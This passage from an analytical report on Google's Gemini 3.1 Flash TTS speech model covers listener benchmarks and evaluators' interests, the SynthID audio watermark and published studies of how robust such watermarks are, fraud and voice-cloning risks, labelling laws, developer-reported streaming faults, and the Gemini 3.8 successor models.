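| Long-form stability | Naturalness, sound quality and identity over longer recordings | Outside top five, at most 3.50 | Kokoro, 3.54 |
| Acoustic quality | Distortion, noise, dropouts | Outside top five, at most 3.34 | Sonic 3.5, 3.37 |

The model did best on scripts that require a performance, which fits the way Google designed it. This is the strongest evidence so far that it follows directions better than its rivals. The two studies of instruction-following described earlier tested only its predecessors. Ayllon and colleagues reworded requests for each system where necessary, but they don't report whether they used audio tags, so the result can't be credited to the tags.

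It's harder to say how weak the model was in the other four dimensions. The table wouldn't distinguish sixth place from twenty-sixth, and the leading scores are close, with 0.07 points between first and fifth place in voice identity. Every Gemini recording also used the Kore voice, and another of the 30 voices might hold steady better or worse when the script calls for shouting.

To calculate the scores for each evaluation, the researchers converted listeners' ratings into standard deviations from the average, used a statistical model to correct for strict and lenient listeners, and averaged the results within each dimension. Some questions had yes-or-no answers and others had a scale from 1 to 5, but all the published scores look like points out of 5, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted the results to that scale. A score of 3.97 in acting is therefore useful for ranking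 the systems on acting, but it doesn't mean that listeners gave the performances almost 4 out of 5, or that the model is better at acting than at expressing emotion.

In August, Kokoro ranked 48th in the Speech Arena, where listeners would prefer Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to it in about 71% of comparisons. But in Hume's test, Kokoro kept its voice and quality over longer recordings better than any other system. A preference score can't reflect that consistency if listeners vote after a few seconds.

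### Are the qualities really independent?

Ayllon and colleagues conclude that naturalness, expressiveness, stable identity and reliability are "largely independent". If that were literally true, a buyer could not use a system's expressiveness to predict its reliability. Their evidence is that different systems lead on different dimensions and none made the top five in all seven.

This evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The paper gives no correlations between the dimensions, although the researchers must have had the data for them, because they used correlations to check which evaluations belonged together. Listeners rated naturalness as one of several questions under acting, long-form stability and acoustic quality, rather than as one of the seven dimensions.

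All three Gemini models ranked in the top five for acting, expressiveness and reliability. Sonic 3.5 and Fish Audio S2 both ranked in the top five for voice identity, long-form stability and acoustic quality. This looks more like two clusters, one for performing a text and the other for keeping the sound steady, than seven separate abilities. The Gemini results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the three models are closely related and probably score similarly.

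Expressiveness may make it harder for a system to keep a stable vocal identity. A system that barely changes its voice when told to scream will sound like the same person throughout, and Ayllon and colleagues report that some systems kept a consistent voice while producing only feeble laughs and gasps. A convincing scream gives listeners more reason to doubt that they are hearing the same speaker. The expressiveness that earned Google first place for expression could therefore partly explain its lower place for identity. Comparing identity scores only among recordings that listeners found equally expressive would test this, but the paper doesn't do so.

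The practical advice still holds despite these objections, because a game studio and a pharmacy's phone line need different things from a voice, and an overall average would not show the difference.

Hume also tested whether AI models that accept audio could replace the human judges. The models' ratings matched people's fairly well when there was a definite answer to check, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly. For expressiveness, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and it fell to 0.25 when Hume removed the evaluations where the text or an explicit instruction made the emotion obvious. Agreement was also poor for acting and voice identity. This weakens the earlier instruction-following results that relied on a Gemini model as judge, especially for instructions that only imply a mood.

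### The evaluators' interests

All three organisations depend on AI companies in some way, if only for access to the models they rank. Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment from providers for listing them or for favourable results, but that doesn't rule out their buying other things from it. Model makers could influence the results more specifically through the choice of voices, because Artificial Analysis lets them request particular ones. Google could have requested the eight of its 30 voices that listeners like best, though any rival with a large catalogue could have done the same.

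Design Arena comes from Arcada Labs. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists Arcada Labs as a three-person company founded in 2025 (*Design Arena*). Design Arena keeps its 500 scored prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them, but this also means outsiders can't check whether the selection is fair.

Hume's position is the most complicated, because it competes with some of the companies it ranks. Its commercial model Octave 2 had 1,052 points in the Speech Arena in August, 160 fewer than Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Hume's benchmark doesn't seem to favor its own speech models, though. It doesn't include Octave, and TADA, an open model from Hume, appears in the paper's appendix but not in the main list, and leads none of the seven dimensions.

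Hume has a stronger interest in the paper's general message that no single score is enough and that AI judges can't yet replace human listeners. It sells custom evaluations on Kairos, the platform it used to collect these ratings, according to its announcement on Hugging Face, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026). The message may be correct, but it is also good for that business.

Hume AI is also linked to Google through its founder, Alan Cowen, who co-wrote Google's announcement of the 3.8 models. Cowen is not one of the paper's 14 authors, and the paper has no statement of competing interests to show whether any financial tie remains. Such a tie would give Hume a reason to favour Google, while competition between the companies would give it a reason to do the opposite.

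The listeners didn't know which system they were hearing, so neither interest could have affected individual ratings. Either could have affected the choice of evaluations, however. Hume collected over a million ratings while developing the benchmark and used some of them to decide which evaluations to keep, dropping those that seemed redundant or didn't distinguish between the systems. The researchers could therefore have known which systems each evaluation favoured before they settled on the final 30.

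## Watermarking and protection against misuse

Google puts a watermark called SynthID, a faint pattern that people shouldn't be able to hear but software can detect, in every recording that Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS makes. Meshram and Gubin wrote at launch that it allows "reliable detection" of AI-generated content and helps to prevent misinformation. Whether it does so depends on what happens to the recording after it leaves Google, and on what people conclude when a detector finds nothing.

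### How SynthID marks a recording

Google described the watermarking method in November 2023, when it began marking music from its Lyria model. According to Google DeepMind, the software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into a waveform.

The usual way to compute a spectrogram is to cut the recording into short overlapping slices and measure the frequencies in each one:

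$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n)\,x(n+mH)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here *x* is the series of sound measurements, *N* is the number of measurements in a slice, *H* is the step from one slice to the next, and *w* fades each slice in and out. The size of *X(m,k)* gives the strength of frequency band *k* in slice *m*.

Google has not published its settings. With typical ones (slices of 1,024 measurements, each starting 256 measurements after the last), ten seconds of Gemini's speech, at 24,000 measurements a second, becomes a grid of nearly half a million values. A watermark can change many of these values, each by too little for a listener to notice, and software designed to look for the pattern can add up the evidence from the whole grid.

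A detector of this general kind turns that evidence into a score and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked recordings but also flags more unmarked ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one unmarked recording in a thousand would flag about 1,000 of every million human recordings a platform checked. Google has published neither its threshold nor its error rates for speech. Short clips are probably harder to classify than long ones because they contain less evidence. Google DeepMind says the same of short passages in SynthID's version for text.

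The detector can also locate the watermark within a file. Google's *SynthID Detector*, the 2025 announcement of a website for checking files, says the site highlights the parts most likely to carry the watermark. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the example of a video in which Gemini finds a watermark in the audio between ten and twenty seconds and none in the visuals. This would help with an interview in which someone has replaced a single answer with synthetic speech.

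PPC Land also notes that the audio watermark is part of the waveform, whereas many other labels are stored in a file's metadata. This matters for 3.1 because raw PCM cannot hold metadata, so any label inside the recording has to be in the sound itself.

### Who can check a recording

For more than a year, only selected testers could use Google's Detector website. Google opened it to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, but users must log in through Google, Apple or OpenAI, as Simons (2026) learned from Google and reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

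Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists several other tools that can check a file for Google's own watermark. The tools differ mainly in whose watermarks they can read.

| Tool | Who can use it | Whose marks it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Search and Chrome | Users of those products | Google |
| SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
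| OpenAI's verification tool | The public | OpenAI |

OpenAI has marked supported audio with SynthID since 31 July 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). ElevenLabs also embeds SynthID, but Google doesn't name ElevenLabs among the partners whose marks the Detector reads, so it makes sense to use ElevenLabs' own check as well for audio suspected of coming from the company.

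All these tools need a file, but a person who answers a fraudulent phone call usually has no recording and has to decide within seconds whether to believe the caller. The watermark is more useful to a journalist with a leaked clip, or to a platform that can scan uploads automatically.

### Can anyone hear it?

Google DeepMind says SynthID uses the properties of the audio to keep the watermark inaudible when it rebuilds the waveform, but doesn't say which properties. A likely candidate is masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch and time.

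Google watermarks all of the model's output, so the recordings that took Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to second place in the Speech Arena should have carried the watermark. Any damage to the sound wasn't enough to put listeners off, which is some indirect evidence that the watermark is hard to hear. A proper test would play people the same recording with and without the watermark and ask them to tell the two apart, but outside researchers can't easily run one because Google doesn't offer an unmarked version.

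### Does it survive editing?

Compressing an audio file could remove an inaudible watermark. Google DeepMind describes its audio watermark as robust to many common modifications, and listed added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed when it announced Lyria in 2023. But Google published no detection rates for these modifications, and it made the claim about music. Speech has more silence and usually a narrower range of frequencies, which leaves less room for a watermark.

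Making a watermark inaudible conflicts with making it durable, because compression saves space by discarding the kind of detail an inaudible watermark is made of. The designer has to put the mark in parts of the sound that a compressor keeps but listeners don't notice, and better compressors leave fewer of those.

The independent study *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) rebuilt nine published audio watermarking schemes and found that none withstood every distortion tested. The tests covered 22 types of distortion in 109 variations, including ordinary signal processing, playing the sound through the air and recording it again, and changes made by other AI models.

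In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025), Özer and colleagues tested four schemes against everyday damage from compression, background noise and reverberation, using speech, music and environmental sounds. Neural codecs, the learned compression described in the first section, were the hardest to survive, even for watermarks trained to survive them. Training against distortions generally helped, but sometimes not enough.

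Deliberate removal is a harder test because the attacker can choose the distortion. O'Reilly and colleagues showed in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (2025) that an attacker could remove leading speech watermarks without knowing how they worked and with little loss of quality. They attribute this weakness to adding the mark after the speech exists. Such a mark sits in fine acoustic detail that has little to do with the words or the voice, so an attacker can remove it and leave both intact. SynthID, as Google describes it, also adds its mark to a finished waveform.

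None of the three studies tested SynthID, whose audio version is not open to researchers in the way the tested schemes were. SynthID may well be stronger, since Google has far more data and computing power than most academic groups and can keep the details secret. But that secrecy also means outsiders must rely almost entirely on Google's claims, and the three studies' results are a good reason to want more evidence.

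The closest thing to a public challenge concerns images. According to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, a May 2026 news report, several people have said they can remove SynthID from pictures, and Google contends that none of their methods works. Google DeepMind (2023) was more cautious when it introduced the image version, saying that it "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations", and the same caution seems right for speech.

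A fraud call can damage an audio watermark even if nobody tries to remove it. A traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 hertz, while Gemini's audio extends to 12,000 hertz, so the line discards most of the range in which the watermark could be. The network then compresses what remains. Google has not published watermark detection results for speech that has gone through a phone call.

### What a missing watermark means

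A recording with no detected SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated, even if the detector never makes a mistake, because many speech generators don't use SynthID. According to the May news report, many public models add no watermark at all. OpenAI's tool gives no verdict when it finds no signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a clean result can tell you. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 suspicious recordings and half of them are synthetic. Of those 50, 20 come from systems whose marks the detector can read, and it finds 19. That leaves 81 recordings with a clean result, of which 31 are synthetic:

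$$P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{no mark found})=\frac{50-19}{100-19}=\frac{31}{81}\approx 38\%$$

Finding no SynthID watermark has lowered the chance that a given recording is synthetic from 50% to 38%. If more companies adopt SynthID, that figure will fall further, but the determined fraudsters a newsroom most needs to catch can pick a system without it.

A positive result is much more informative, but it doesn't prove deception, because Google's mark is also on training videos made in Vids and on audiobooks whose publishers openly use a synthetic narrator.

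### Safety testing and content policies

Google could also prevent some misuse by refusing to generate the audio. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the related conversation model, describes the safety work in general terms. Google DeepMind says it ran automated and human evaluations during and after training, had specialist teams test the model against its policies, and carried out ethics and safety reviews before release. It also used red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The card gives no safety scores, so it's unclear how often the model failed.

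The policies aim to prevent six kinds of content in particular:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

These categories suit a model that writes its own replies. A TTS model reads out text that someone else supplies, and whether that text is harmful may depend on who hears it and what they believe about the caller. For example, a criminal could use almost the same text as the bank's fraud alert in Google's prompting guide. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which the card cites, forbids scams and deceptive impersonation, but an automatic check of the text can't show whether the customer is a bank.

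Google relied on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assess the most severe risks. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach any of them when tested with its extended reasoning mode, Deep Think. Google judged Flash Live less capable than Pro and concluded that it was unlikely to reach them either.

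That argument appears in the March 2026 version of the card, before Google DeepMind extended it to the TTS model, so it is evidence only of how Google assessed Flash Live. The same reasoning would apply even more easily to the TTS model, which can do less than Flash Live, but that is an inference, not a finding by Google.

The argument is sound for dangers that grow with general ability, such as help with designing a weapon, but weaker for dangers that come from the voice. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers in text, so testers can learn little from it about whether a warm, hesitant voice makes people more willing to hand over a password.

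### Fraud without a copied voice

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS does not offer voice replication, so it can't be used for the most direct form of impersonation, in which a criminal copies a person's voice from a social media clip and phones her parents with it. A style prompt might bring a prebuilt voice a little closer to a real person's, but the model has no sample to match, and anyone who knows that person well would probably notice the difference.

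Many frauds don't need a familiar voice. Few people know what their bank's security department, the tax office or a courier sounds like, so an invented speaker is enough. The features that make the model good at acting also make an invented speaker more convincing. It can sound calm, rushed or apologetic on request, in more than 70 languages, so poor Polish, for example, is less likely to give away a criminal calling someone in Warsaw.

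Cost is no obstacle to misuse. At Google's stated rate, a 30-second message uses 750 audio tokens and costs 1.5 cents. Ten thousand messages, each addressing a different person by name, would cost about $150, or half that in batch mode. A caller who wants to respond to the victim also needs a speech recogniser and a text model to write the replies, but developers routinely combine these parts to build ordinary phone agents.

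Invented speakers can also mislead the public. A fake voice message from an unnamed nurse or election worker doesn't have to imitate a real person, and it is hard to disprove because no real person can come forward to deny having said it.

The lack of voice replication reduced one kind of harm on Google's service but had little effect on others. It also did not stop people from cloning voices with products that several rival companies already sold.

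### Consent and regional limits in Gemini 3.8

Google replaced that protection with a consent check in September 2026, when it added voice replication to Gemini 3.8. A customer supplies about 30 seconds of someone's speech and a second recording in which that person agrees to have their voice copied. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's system checks that both recordings come from the same speaker before it creates the voice.

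The second recording makes the check much stronger than a tick box, because a stranger with a clip from a podcast can't just declare that the speaker agreed. But matching voices don't show that the speaker understood what they were agreeing to, or that nobody pressured or tricked them into it. The check also has to detect synthetic consent recordings. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* calls the process "secure" and "consent-based" but gives no error rates.

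Google deletes a stored copy of a voice after a year without use. Developers who prefer not to store the voice with Google can instead hold a key to it themselves, but the key expires after seven days. Recordings in a copied voice carry a SynthID watermark and a C2PA credential, a signed record of a file's origin that follows an industry standard. The credential can hold more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI, which uses both, notes that uploading a file or changing its format can remove the credential.

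Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that Google AI Studio blocks voice replication in several places, including the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois. Google has not explained why, but the reason may be legal, since Texas and Illinois both have strict laws on biometric data, which includes voiceprints.

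Illinois requires a company to give written notice of why it is collecting such data and for how long, and to obtain a written release. Loevy's lawsuit, *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), accuses Google of ignoring those requirements. The complaint also lists earlier settlements, including one for $8.75 million over voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren. A spoken recording of consent may not count as a written release, so the method Google chose for 3.8 might not be enough in Illinois.

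Texas law requires companies to destroy biometric data within a reasonable time. Google paid the state $1.375 billion in 2025 over claims that included collecting biometric data without consent, according to PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025). Leaving two states out of a launch costs little compared with a payment of that size.

### The legal duty to mark synthetic audio

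Some places now require watermarking by law. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to give systems on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, released in April, qualifies for the extension, but this made little difference because Google had marked the model's audio since its release. It is hard to tell whether SynthID is robust enough to satisfy the law without published detection rates. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

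Google's customers also have duties under the Act. A business that uses a synthetic voice on its phone line must design the line so that callers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art, satire and fiction. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. The voice of an invented nurse who resembles no real person might fall outside that definition, but a fake call that claims to come from a real bank probably wouldn't. Google must mark the audio in both cases.

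China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for synthetic speech that could mislead people, a label that listeners can hear, such as a spoken notice. SynthID can't meet the second requirement because its watermark is inaudible.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires providers to embed a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio that identifies the provider and the system, and to offer a free public tool for detecting it. Lawmakers moved the act's start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules.

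## Reported faults and the replacement by Gemini 3.8

Developers who tried to build products on Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS reported on Google's developer forum that speech broke off early, recordings took too long to arrive, and the same voice could sound like a different person from one request to the next. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the faults occur.

### Speech that breaks off or arrives late

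Streaming lets a program play the start of a recording while the model is still generating the rest. Google added it to 3.1 on 17 June 2026, two months after launch, according to its changelog. In the forum thread *Gemini-3.1-flash-tts-preview*, a developer of museum audio guides reported that streamed French narration often stopped partway. The developer sent texts of seven lengths three times each with streaming, and also sent them without it.

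| Approximate length of speech | Complete recordings with streaming | Without streaming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3 of 3 | Complete |
| 40 seconds | 3 of 3 | Complete |
| 57 seconds | 3 of 3 | Complete |
| 70 seconds | 2 of 3 | Complete |
| 89 seconds | 2 of 3 | Complete |
| 106 seconds | 0 of 3 | Complete |
| 125 seconds or more | 0 of 3 | Complete |

Each response ends with a code that shows why the model stopped. Complete recordings had the code STOP and incomplete ones had OTHER, but the server reported success in both cases. A program that checks only for errors would treat a fragment as a finished recording. Google also charged for the audio in the fragments. The fault occurred on both Vertex AI and the Gemini API.

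Later tests in the same thread don't fit the fixed limit of about a minute that these results suggest. On 25 July, a developer streamed one 141-word French text in all 30 voices. Fifteen recordings were complete, at 55 to 62 seconds, and the other 15 stopped between 8 and 58 seconds. In a repeat two hours later, only seven of the 30 were complete. Some voices that had failed now worked, and some that had worked now failed, so the choice of voice was probably not the cause. Like the earlier tests, these came from a museum guide, so one team may have run both sets.

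Aoede was the only voice to finish all eight of its attempts that day, which could be luck. If each of the 30 voices had eight attempts and a 50% chance of finishing each one, there would be an 11% chance that at least one voice would finish all eight.

Sending about 70 words at a time made the failures rarer but didn't end them. The app also checked the code and the length of each recording, and tried again up to three times if either was wrong. Retries help less when most attempts fail. At the failure rate of the second July test, and assuming that attempts fail independently, three in a row would fail with a probability of

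$$\left(\frac{23}{30}\right)^3\approx 0.45$$

Google replied on 23 June that it had reproduced the fault and would work on a fix. In its last reply in the thread, Google said that streaming was ready for production use, called 3.1 "an older preview model" and recommended the 3.8 models for long narration. It didn't mention a fix for 3.1.

Turning streaming off avoided the cut-offs, but the developer then waited about 77 seconds for 136 seconds of speech from a model that Google advertises as "low-latency". The model generated speech at almost 1.8 times playback speed, so streaming would have removed most of the wait if it had worked. Without streaming, a recording of the maximum length, just under 11 minutes, would take more than six minutes to arrive at the same speed.

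A museum with a fixed script can generate everything in advance. An app that needs speech on demand can request short pieces without streaming and play each one while the model generates the next. At the measured speed, a 15-second piece would be ready in eight or nine seconds. But each piece is a separate request, and the voice may change between pieces.

The forum thread *Bug Report* describes a more abrupt failure in AI Studio. The model spoke the first two words of a paragraph in Brazilian Portuguese, then stopped, and the web page froze. The user had pasted in a detailed description of the voice, set the temperature to about 0.8 and put tags such as [whispering] in the text.

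The user says this happened consistently but doesn't report trying the paragraph without the description or the tags, or outside AI Studio, so the cause could be the prompt, the model or the website. One of the user's two example voices, Callisto, isn't among Google's 30, which makes the report harder to reproduce. The thread has no reply from Google.

### Why a voice can change between requests

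In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a developer testing the model for a multilingual product praised its naturalness but reported voice drift. With the same voice and settings, one recording would sound right and the next would sound like a different speaker. Pitch, timbre and apparent age could all change, and a later recording might return to the original voice. The developer called this the main obstacle to using the model in production.

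The developer reached the model through another company's gateway, which passes requests on to Google. The gateway could have altered the settings, and the developer asked Google whether to repeat the test without it. No answer from Google appears in this thread either.

Drift is still what one would expect from a model that generates a fresh performance each time. Let *v* be the name of the voice, *x* the text and directions, and *z* the qualities that make a speaker recognisable, such as timbre and apparent age. The probability of a particular recording *a* can then be written as

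$$p(a\mid x,v)=\int p(a\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x,v)\,dz$$

The equation shows only that a voice name and a text are compatible with a range of speakers. The model need not choose *z* in a separate step, because the first audio tokens it generates narrow that range to one speaker. Later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so the speaker tends to stay the same for the rest of the recording. The next request starts without that audio, so its speaker can be slightly different.

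A voice drifts less when the range *p(z | x, v)* is narrower. Training can narrow it by teaching the model that "Kore" always means the same person. A lower temperature should also narrow it, but may make the reading less lively. Directions can shift the range because *x* includes them, so a prompt that describes a weary old sailor may change the speaker's age as well as the mood.

This affects long projects most, because the speaker can change with each request. If an audiobook takes 55 requests, listeners will hear any change where the segments join. Google advises splitting long scripts to keep the quality steady, but this adds more joins.

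Google's guide to the 3.8 models supports part of this explanation. According to Google, the most common cause of drift is long Audio Profiles and Director's Notes that developers carry over from earlier models. Google tells developers to leave age, gender and names out of the style field. It also warns against instructions such as "do not switch speaker identity", because any extra text increases drift.

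Google says it trained the 3.8 models to rely first on an audio reference for the voice, so a written description of the speaker competes with it. Google has not said whether 3.1 uses a reference in the same way, and it encouraged long profiles for that model. The developer who reported drift in 3.1 doesn't mention using one, so a shorter prompt might not have helped.

### The 3.8 models

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS on 23 September 2026, though its changelog dates the release to 22 September. Constantin reported that Google intends Flash for creative work such as games, audiobooks and podcasts, and the cheaper Flash-Lite for dubbing and voice agents. Keverenge reported that Flash was rolling out to Gemini Notebook and Flash-Lite to Google Vids, where 3.1 had been generating voiceovers since April.

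Google names Flash-Lite, not Flash, as the replacement for 3.1.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 30 | The same 30 names, plus a library of about 2,000 | As for Flash |
| Languages | More than 70 | More than 130 | More than 100 |
| Voice design | No | Yes | Yes, though probably only with voices made in Flash |
| Voice replication | No | Yes | Yes |
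| Default output | Raw PCM | WAV file | WAV file |
| Streaming | Since June 2026 | Yes, as raw PCM | Yes, as raw PCM |
| Output limit in tokens | 16,384 | 64K | 64K |
| Price per million audio tokens | $20 | $9, rising to $18 on 1 January 2027 | $6, rising to $12 on 1 January 2027 |
| Status | Preview | Generally available | Generally available |

Google DeepMind and the Gemini API changelog list both new models as generally available, but Google Cloud's price list still labelled them as previews in late November. A company that avoids preview software would need to check the terms of the service it uses.

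Google's pages give different sizes for the voice library: more than 150 voices in the changelog, hundreds in the developer guide, and both "over a thousand" and "thousands" on the product page. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground*, built a small web tool that loads the catalogue, which contained 2,089 voices on launch day. Developers can search the catalogue by language, accent, pitch and intended use, and it includes regional voices for Mexican Spanish, Quebec French and Scots English.

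With voice design, a developer describes a speaker once and receives a short sample and an identifier to use in later requests. A project can store up to 200 designed and replicated voices in total. Google DeepMind says that only Flash can create a voice from a description, while the developer guide lists voice design for both models. Both statements may be true if designed voices work like remixed ones. Google added voice remixing on 4 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog, a developer modifies an existing voice with Flash and can then use the result in either model.

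The new output limit allows about 43 minutes of speech at Google's stated 25 tokens a second, four times as much as before. The input limit is still 8K tokens, enough for about 36 minutes of English, so requests now reach the input limit first. A ten-hour novel needs at least 17 requests instead of 55, which leaves fewer places where the voice can change. News reports of consistent audio "lasting hours" must refer to audio joined from several requests.

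Customers who move to Flash-Lite lose some languages. Of the 77 languages in Google Cloud's table for the earlier speech models, ten are on Google's 3.8 list for Flash but not for Flash-Lite: Albanian, Burmese, Finnish, Lithuanian, Luxembourgish, Sindhi, Slovenian, Swahili, Swedish and Thai. A customer who needs Thai or Swedish speech would have to use Flash, which costs one and a half times as much as Flash-Lite.

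Five more (Konkani, Latin, Malagasy, Ukrainian and Urdu) are missing from the 3.8 list altogether. The list may be incomplete, since Ukrainian was previously among the 24 generally available locales. Customers who use those languages should test the new models before they switch.

### What the migration fixes and what it leaves

Besides moving directions into the separate style field, a developer has to change how a program chooses voices and saves audio.

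Google recommends replacing a long profile with a designed voice, then using that voice's identifier with an empty or very short style field. This removes the text that Google blames for most of the drift. A programmer can also keep an old voice name such as Kore, but Google doesn't promise that it will sound the same in the new generation. The narrator's voice could therefore change between volumes of an audiobook series begun with 3.1.

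The change of voices also leaves dialogue limited to two speakers per request, both of whom must use prebuilt voices. A game studio that designs its own character voices has to generate each line separately and join the recordings, and a character's voice can drift from one line to the next.

Google recommends that voice agents send a separate request for each turn and split long replies into shorter turns. This shortens the wait for the first words, but makes it more important to keep the voice consistent between requests, because a single phone call may involve dozens of them.

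The second change is to the file format. Without streaming, the 3.8 models return ready-to-play WAV files, so old code that adds a header now adds a second one. The player then reads Google's 44-byte header as 22 audio samples, which last just under a millisecond and may be heard as a click. Joining several files without removing their headers can cause a click at each join. Developers can delete the code that adds the header or request raw PCM from Google.

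They can also request mu-law or A-law, the compressed formats that telephone networks use, which saves a phone agent a conversion.

None of this addresses the cut-offs. Streamed audio still arrives as raw PCM, and Google says streaming works the same way as before. Only a change to the models or the servers behind them could have removed the fault, so developers should keep checking that each recording ended normally and has a plausible length. The migration might help with the failure after two words if the long voice description caused it, but nobody has established that it did.

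### Test results for 3.8

Google compares the new models with 3.1 using scores from Voice Arena, another blind listening contest. The table gives Google DeepMind's published scores, and the last two columns are calculated from them with the Elo formula.

| Language | 3.1 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 3.8 Flash-Lite | Expected to prefer 3.8 Flash to 3.1 | Expected to prefer Flash-Lite to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
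| English | 1,051 | 1,061 | 1,087 | 51% | 55% |
| Japanese | 1,148 | 1,232 | 1,152 | 62% | 51% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,094 | 1,104 | 1,134 | 51% | 56% |
| Vietnamese | 1,099 | 1,135 | 1,156 | 55% | 58% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1,135 | 1,204 | 1,181 | 60% | 57% |
| Hindi | 1,086 | 1,106 | 1,076 | 53% | 49% |
| Mexican Spanish | 1,092 | 1,152 | 1,146 | 59% | 58% |

The gains are modest in most languages. In English, the more expensive model is ten points ahead of 3.1 but behind both Flash-Lite and Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, which scored 1,068. In Hindi, Flash-Lite scored slightly lower than the model it replaces. Google DeepMind gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

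Hume AI's tests show a larger improvement. On its overall index, which combines reliability and expressiveness, Gemini 3.1 scored 0.783, Flash-Lite 0.914 and Flash 0.920. On two-speaker recordings, Gemini 3.1 scored 3.60 and Flash 4.14. The score for control through a single style tag barely changed, from 4.31 to 4.34. Hume is linked to Google through its founder, so these scores are less independent than an outside laboratory's.

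Flash also came first in Hume's test of voice design, but only narrowly, with 71.4 points to 70.8 for ElevenLabs. Its clearest lead was in accents, at 60.8 to 45.4. ElevenLabs did better at producing a single requested vocal quality, at 76.6 to 74.6.

Neither new model led Artificial Analysis's English ranking in late November.

The evidence on drift is indirect. Google DeepMind claims "major improvements in long-form stability" over 3.1 but gives no separate figure. The nearest measurement is Hume's score for human-like variation, which falls when a voice varies either less or more across turns than a person's. Flash scored 4.58 and Flash-Lite 4.51, up from 3.95 for 3.1, while ElevenLabs v3 scored 5.00. A monotonous voice could score low even if it always sounded like the same speaker, so the higher scores don't show that the new voices drift less.

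There is even less evidence about cut-offs. In its forum reply, Google recommends 3.8 and asks developers to report any remaining problems, but gives no test results. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the July test with 3.8 Flash, though its 30 one-minute recordings would use 45,000 audio tokens and cost about 40 cents.

Flash is probably faster than 3.1. Willison used it to generate a 78-second conversation in about 20 seconds, more than twice the speed the museum developer measured with 3.1, though this compares only two recordings of different texts. Willison's recording cost 2.74 cents, compared with about 1.8 cents at Google Cloud's price and token rate, and he doesn't explain the difference. At the cost he reported, an hour of speech comes to $1.26, still less than the $1.80 for 3.1 based on Google's figures.

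### Whether 3.1 is still available

Google was still selling 3.1 in late November 2026, when the model was on Google Cloud's price list. Google doesn't appear to have set a shutdown date for it. Google's changelog had no shutdown notice for the model by 13 October, and Releasebot's copy of the changelog has none from 27 October to 3 December.

Google may give little notice before it shuts down Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a forum thread about another model, a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung promised at least two weeks' notice before a preview model shuts down. According to its changelog, Google gave 18 days' notice for the preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a text model, in May 2026, but only 11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in February.

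Google then redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to its successor. A redirect from 3.1 to either 3.8 model would keep old programs running but could change what listeners hear, because the new models treat the whole text field as a transcript. The request "Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!" might produce a recording that begins with "Say cheerfully".
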